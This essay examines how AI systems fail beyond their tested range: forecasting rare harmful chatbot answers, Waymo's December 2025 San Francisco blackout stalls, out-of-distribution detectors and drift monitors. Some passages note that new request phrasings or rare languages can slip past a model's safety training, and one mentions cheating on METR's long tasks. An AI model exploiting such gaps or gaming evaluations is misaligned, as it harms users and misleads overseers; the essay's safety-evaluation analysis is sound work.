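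With voting alone, o4-mini had solved 16% of the puzzles with 12 checkers of each colour. In the 2025 study, models were already failing with four of each colour, a puzzle that takes 24 moves. The comparison isn't a fair measure of progress, because the newer models had the solution method and a system built around them. That system also used a lot of tokens, about 43 million for each GPT-5.2 attempt at the largest puzzle. Still, these results are evidence against a fixed barrier. Different models also had trouble with largely different steps, which suggests that a step's difficulty depends more on the model than on the puzzle. OpenAI has since released several stronger models, so the puzzle sizes at which GPT-5.2 failed are already out of date.

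### From a thousand queries to a million

A failure can also be too rare to appear in any test of practical size. If a test of 1,000 queries produces no harmful answers, the rule of three implies only that the rate of harmful answers is probably below 0.3%.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from the same queries by using each query's probability p of producing the unwanted behaviour. A model may refuse a dangerous request 9,999 times and comply once, so queries that all passed the test may still differ greatly in p. Researchers can estimate p by sampling many answers or, for one specific answer, calculate it directly from the model.

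The method converts each probability into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises with p. It then assumes that, among the riskiest queries, the share with a score above ψ follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

log(share) = a × ψ + b.

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. This assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample, and it holds for many common distributions. To find the risk that one query in n exceeds, they set the share to 1/n and solve for the score:

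ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a.

Suppose a line fitted to a test of 1,000 queries implies that one query in 100 has a risk of at least 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has a risk of at least 10⁻⁴. Then a is about −5.7 and b about −19.5. Going from 100 to 1,000 queries multiplies the exponent by two thirds, from −6 to −4, and the line implies that every further tenfold increase in queries will do the same.

| Number of queries | Forecast risk of the riskiest query |
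|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

A tester who took one answer to each of the 1,000 queries would probably have seen only safe answers. The forecast is that a million queries will include one that gets an unsafe answer about once in 15 tries.

For their main test, the researchers had a model write 100,000 requests for harmful instructions about each of 19 dangerous substances. They fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 of them and forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were wrong by an average factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. However, 72% of the main method's forecasts were within a factor of ten, so a minority of very bad ones must account for much of the average. Most of the probabilities were also tiny, and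 the average error was below two percentage points. Setting the risk too low would give a developer false confidence, and the main method did this in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler one.

The researchers also ran a smaller test closer to real use, sampling whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The forecast of the highest risk was off by 17 percentage points on average. In 75% of cases, it correctly predicted whether any query would succeed more than half the time. Such forecasts are useful for deciding where to look for trouble, but they are too uncertain to certify that a model is safe.

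### The same queries, only more of them

Jones and colleagues assume that the queries in the test and in use come from the same distribution. They need this assumption because the line describes the riskiest queries in one population, and another population's line may be quite different. Suppose someone publishes a new way of phrasing requests after the release, it succeeds half the time, and one user in 10,000 adopts it. Among 100,000 queries, about ten would then have a risk of 50%. The forecast in the table gives only 1.7% for the riskiest, because none of the ten scores behind it came from queries with the new phrasing.

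The assumption is least safe for deliberate misuse, because people who want harmful answers look for weaknesses in the particular model they are using. Jones and colleagues suggest that developers get representative queries from past traffic or a small trial release, but acknowledge that this doesn't cover changes over time.

The forecast can fail even if the distribution stays the same. If one query in 50,000 is in a rare language in which the model's safety training works poorly, a test of 1,000 queries has only a 2% chance of including one, while 100,000 queries have an 86% chance. The line fitted to the small test would describe the risk in common languages and continue smoothly past the point where the real risk jumps. As in the checkers problem, the forecast's accuracy depends on whether the cause of the large failures already has some effect, however weak, in the small sample.

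The published test also stops at 90,000 queries for the highest risk and at 500,000 for the chance of at least one harmful answer. The researchers expect the line to extend to real deployments with billions of queries, but they haven't shown that it does.

### Checking the extrapolations

Each of these methods gives a numerical prediction, so researchers can check it by withholding the most extreme data and predicting it from the rest. METR could fit its curve only to tasks that take less than four hours, then use it to predict success on tasks of four to 16 hours. It would decide beforehand how to treat cheating, use a proper scoring rule to score the predictions, and repeat the test for every model it has evaluated. If the predictions were about as accurate near 16 hours as below four hours, an estimated horizon somewhat beyond 16 hours would deserve some trust. If they weren't, METR would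 need longer tasks, which a better curve could not replace.

Companies that run AI models on long tasks could record when each unwanted action occurred and compare the hourly rate in the first hour with the rates in the tenth and the hundredth, counting only runs that were still going. If the rate stayed constant over time in many kinds of task, many short runs would be enough to estimate the total risk. If it rose, the tests would have to last about as long as the real work.

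Forecasts of rare behaviours need to be tested on real traffic. For each of dozens of harmful behaviours, a company would use 10,000 recorded queries to forecast how many of a new model's first ten million answers will show it, and would register these forecasts before release. Afterwards it would count the real cases and make a second set of forecasts from 10,000 of the new queries. If only the second set was right, the queries had changed. If both were wrong by a similar amount, the straight-line extrapolation would probably be the cause.

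Counting the real cases will be the hard part. If a behaviour occurs once in a million answers, ten million answers contain about ten cases. An automated grader that wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000 would add about 1,000 false alarms. People could check that many by hand, but ten billion answers would produce about a million false alarms.

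## Detecting and restricting use outside the tested range

Testing will always leave some limits undiscovered, so a company that releases an AI system also has to decide where the system may run and how to detect when conditions change. Makers of automated vehicles have long restricted where their systems run by defining an operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which a vehicle may drive itself, such as certain streets, speeds and kinds of weather. In California, a company that wants to carry passengers without a driver must submit a statement and map of its ODD, according to a filing by the robotaxi company Waymo (2026) with the state's Public Utilities Commission.

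A restriction can prevent a failure even if nobody knows where the limit is. The waterworks could have barred its model from making predictions for demand above 80, the highest in its records, without knowing the plant's capacity. But such a rule works only if it covers the variable that matters. An ODD usually describes the surroundings of a single vehicle, but the breakdown of Waymo's service in San Francisco in December 2025 depended on how many vehicles needed help at once.

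### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. At one point the outage affected 130,000 customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross, and the company reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes, however, a car sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for an answer.

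Waymo's filing states that its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first hours of the outage. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above their usual level. Answers slowed, some cars waited at junctions, and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help. These stops, about two per car, are what the county transportation authority, SFCTA, described as over 1,500 stalled robotaxis. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the car in at least 63 cases. Some stops had other causes, such as congestion, so comparing the stops with the 7,000 crossings does not give a failure rate for dark signals.

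City records give a better idea of the harm. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents with automated vehicles that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The agency warns that its staff recorded only some of the incidents because they had more urgent work.

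Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The published facts support him. In February 2026 Waymo reported that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty at any given time (The Star, *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*, 2026). They serve the whole fleet, so how long a car waits depends on how many other cars need help.

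A simplified calculation shows how abruptly such a limit can take effect. Suppose that N cars share c agents, that each answer takes m minutes, and that a car drives for T minutes after each answer before it asks again. The agents need N × m/c minutes to answer every car once. If requests come at regular intervals, each car waits for

max(0, N × m/c − m − T)

minutes per request. With 800 cars, 70 agents and one-minute answers, the agents need 11.4 minutes to answer the whole fleet. Cars that ask every 20 minutes don't wait at all. If a blackout makes them ask after every five minutes of driving, each waits about 5.4 minutes every time. With 400 cars, the wait would be zero even in the blackout. Apart from the number of agents, these figures are invented, and Waymo declined to tell city officials its ratio of remote operators to cars. But they show why testing one car at a thousand dark signals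 would not have exposed the problem, and why a smaller fleet might not have either. Waymo wrote that it had introduced the confirmation rule early in its deployment, and that the rule had worked in smaller outages.

Waymo could have found this limit beforehand with the same kind of arithmetic, using its own records of how often cars send requests for help at dark signals. There had also been a warning during another emergency in June 2025, when, according to SFMTA, dispatchers called the hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without an effective response. The hotline is separate from remote assistance, but in both cases people outside the cars could not keep up with demand.

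Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests for remote assistance and a way to mark a region as blacked out. According to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), a Waymo product director told city officials that cars in such a region no longer need to contact remote assistance at dark traffic lights. This removes the bottleneck, but also the human check at crossings where a car would previously have requested one, so the cars' own decisions in a blackout now matter more.

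### Flagging unfamiliar inputs

A car that asks for confirmation is using a common safeguard, in which software flags a doubtful case and passes it to a person. Many researchers have tried to make classifiers do this for any input unlike their training data. Some detectors use the classifier's confidence, which is the highest probability it gives to any of its classes:

confidence = maxₖ P(class k | input).

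Some detectors flag an input if the network's confidence is below a threshold. Others flag it if its features, the numbers the network calculates just before it chooses a class, are far from those of the training examples.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither type measures whether an input is new. A classifier trained on cats and dogs learns only what separates cats from dogs. If a picture of an aeroplane happens to have some of the features that mark a dog, the classifier will be confident that it is a dog. A photograph of a cat and a dog together may leave the classifier unsure, even though it saw many such photographs in training.

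Both errors occurred in their tests. The researchers trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used its features to detect dogs. The detector scored 0.537 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, because the network's training had never required it to learn how dogs differ from cats. On ImageNet, confidence-based detectors scored only about 0.6 at separating familiar photographs containing several objects from photographs of new kinds of object.

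The team also set the threshold so that detectors accepted 95% of familiar images. Across 14 networks, confidence-based detectors accepted more than 60% of the new images on average. That is better than chance, since a detector that ignored the image would also accept 95% of new images, but it can still be of little practical use. If 1,000 of a million daily inputs were new, the detector would catch fewer than 400 of them and raise about 50,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct.

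For a language model that classified how two sentences relate, the detectors accepted over 95% of the examples from one new dataset and over 92% from another. The first result may be harmless, because the task is the same and only the source of the sentences differs, so the model may well answer correctly. Detecting inputs from a new source is different from detecting inputs the model will get wrong, and a hospital usually cares more about the latter.

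Several proposed remedies share a weakness. Training a network on examples of unfamiliar images, for instance, helps if later surprises resemble those examples. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of "something else". The network then recognised bottles and cans as something else, but not hamsters and mice. In another experiment, teaching a network to be unsure about a varied set of outside images improved detection of new classes in most tests, but cut accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of familiar classes, of the kind a new camera might produce.

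Larger networks do better, but progress is slow. To estimate the best possible result for a feature-based detector, the researchers trained a classifier on the features of both familiar and new images, an advantage no real detector has. On a difficult comparison, even with the largest network they tried, this classifier would misorder more than 5% of pairs of one familiar and one new image.

The underlying difficulty shows up in Bayes' rule. The odds that an input x is new are proportional to

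P(x | new) / P(x | familiar).

Even a perfect model of the familiar data gives only the denominator of the ratio, and estimating the numerator requires some idea of what new inputs will look like. Testing was hard in the first place because that information was missing.

This is a strong case against relying on classifiers to detect every kind of novelty, but it doesn't rule out simpler checks. If engineers know which variable matters, they can set an alarm for values outside its recorded range, and a demand of 130 would trigger it. Checks on single variables miss new combinations of values that are each within range, such as the wind and humidity before the Dubai flood. They also miss a change like the one in San Francisco if they run separately in each car, because a dark traffic light looked much the same at 1 p.m. as at 6 p.m. An alarm on the total number of requests, like the one Waymo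 has added, can detect that change.

### Detecting a loss of performance

Monitoring software can also look at batches of inputs and estimate whether the model has become less accurate. Nguyen and colleagues developed a method called D3M for cases where the correct outcomes arrive late or never. It has three steps:

1. Train a network whose last layer produces a range of plausible outputs for each input, so that the software can draw many alternative sets of answers.
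2. Take batches of m familiar inputs that the network was not trained on. For each batch, find the alternative set of answers that differs most from the network's usual answers, and record the share of inputs on which they differ.
3. Do the same with batches of new inputs, and raise an alarm if the share is higher than in, say, 90% of the familiar batches.

The recorded share is

φ = maxₖ (1/m) × Σ 1{alternative answer k to input i ≠ usual answer to input i}.

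D3M is based on the idea that plausible answers differ more on inputs where the network is likely to be wrong. Unlike some rival methods, it doesn't need the training data once the model is in use, which matters to a hospital that can't keep patient records on every device.

The table shows how often D3M raised an alarm when the model had in fact become less accurate.

| New data | 10 inputs | 20 inputs | 50 inputs |
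|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue images from another hospital | 89% | 93% | 99% |
| Rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| Heart disease records from other hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% |

The heart disease results varied greatly between the ten runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points for batches of 50. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that D3M is noisier than competing methods. The best of these, Detectron, detected 83% of cases on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 set with 50 inputs, but it needs the training data and further training during use.

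A useful monitor must also avoid raising alarms when a change does no harm. Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict deaths within 14 days, then applied it to later half-years. Its performance hardly changed, and D3M raised few false alarms. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups with more and more patients of other ages, D3M detected the drop in performance. The hospital would still have to decide how many false alarms it can tolerate. With the false-alarm rate set at 10%, a monitor that checks one batch a day would raise about 36 false alarms a year even if the patients did not change.

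D3M's guarantees depend on assumptions about the shift. Like the accuracy estimates based on agreement between networks, D3M misses changes that leave the inputs the same, such as a new treatment that halves the death rate.

### Reproducing the shift on old data

An alarm doesn't show engineers what has gone wrong. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded listening may fall because people are listening less, which makes them more likely to leave. It may also fall because the software has failed to match some users to their listening records and entered zeros, even though their behaviour hasn't changed. The model receives similar inputs in both cases, but it will make different errors.

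The method reproduces both kinds of change on older data with known outcomes. If the age field is now missing for 60% of users, the software deletes it for 60% of the old users and fills the gaps as the live system does. It then reweights the old users to match the current ones on the variables the fault has not affected, runs the model on the altered data, and compares the predictions with the known outcomes.

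Leest and colleagues tested this on real datasets with simulated faults. The table gives the average error in estimating the model's current accuracy, in percentage points, when the fault was missing data.

| Prediction task | Assume the old accuracy | Reweight only | Reproduce both changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve benchmark tasks (average) | 3.38 | 2.55 | 1.70 |
| Subscribers leaving | 13.45 | 4.87 | 2.95 |
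| Loan defaults | 6.71 | 1.80 | 1.46 |

Reproducing both changes also gave the best estimates in most of the other comparisons. The method can also estimate how much a repair would help. In one simulated week, a large share of users had lost their profile data, but restoring it would have helped little. Correcting a changed payment category would have helped the most, even though that fault affected fewer records.

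These results come from favourable conditions, because in the main experiments the researchers told the software which faults were present. In another test with four faults at once, the estimates got worse as fewer faults were identified. The method also requires old users who resemble the current ones, and the relation between the variables used for matching and everything else, including the outcomes, must stay the same. It couldn't estimate the waterworks model's error at a demand of 130, because there is no comparable old day to reweight.

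In week 8 of a twelve-week illustration, the model's performance dropped sharply, and the method missed it. The share of subscribers leaving had nearly doubled since the previous week, for reasons the researchers could not establish. The faults they had added did not cause the drop in performance. Outcomes took 37 days to arrive, so a company relying on the method would have learned of the problem more than a month late.

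### More testing or a gradual release

In a staged release, a company starts with a few users or places and expands if nothing goes wrong. Real use can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. For example, limited internal use exposed the failures of OpenAI's long-running model, and the company paused access. More testing before release delays the system's benefits and takes staff time and computing. A staged release needs less testing in advance, but its first failures affect real people.

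The number of failures before a company stops a faulty system is roughly

k + p × r × d,

where k is the number of failures it takes to notice the problem, p the failure rate per use, r the number of uses per day and d the delay in days between noticing and stopping. Suppose that one use in 10,000 fails, a full release has a million uses a day, the company notices after three failures and it needs two days to respond. A full release would cause about 203 failures. A release to 1% of users would cause about five, although the company would need about three days instead of 45 minutes to see the first three.

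Reducing r or d can't bring the total below k, and k is at least 1. One failure hardly matters if it is a wrong song recommendation, but if it is a death, or an agent publishing thousands of medical records, monitoring can't undo it, though it can prevent another. Testing beforehand can find such a fault without harming anyone. However, by the rule of three, it takes about 30 million tests without a failure to put the failure rate below one in 10 million, and that bound applies only to the conditions tested.

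For severe failures, it is therefore safer to restrict what the system can do. A company can keep an agent from deleting records permanently, or require a person to approve large payments. But as Waymo's experience shows, a change in conditions can make thousands of systems request approval at once. The fallback for unanswered requests matters too. Stopping is sensible for a single car, but a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others. It suggests that clearing such a jam may be difficult if the operator treats each car as independent.

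California already approves robotaxis in stages, with separate permits for pilots and full deployment. The commission originally required companies to attest to 30 days of operation so that their fleets would gain experience on the state's roads before carrying passengers. In its filing, Waymo opposes requiring a new attestation each time an experienced company changes its operational design domain in a way that affects its passenger safety plan. San Francisco's agencies want companies to test their emergency plans in joint exercises and update them as their fleets grow. The power cut supports the city's position, because experience with a small fleet could not show whether the support staff would cope with a large one.

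Outsiders also need data to check how a released system performs. California's regulators require companies to report long stops, but Waymo claims confidentiality for its regular reports. It disclosed the December total voluntarily. City officials still don't know where the cars stopped or for how long, so they can't check whether the stops clustered near fire stations or hospitals.
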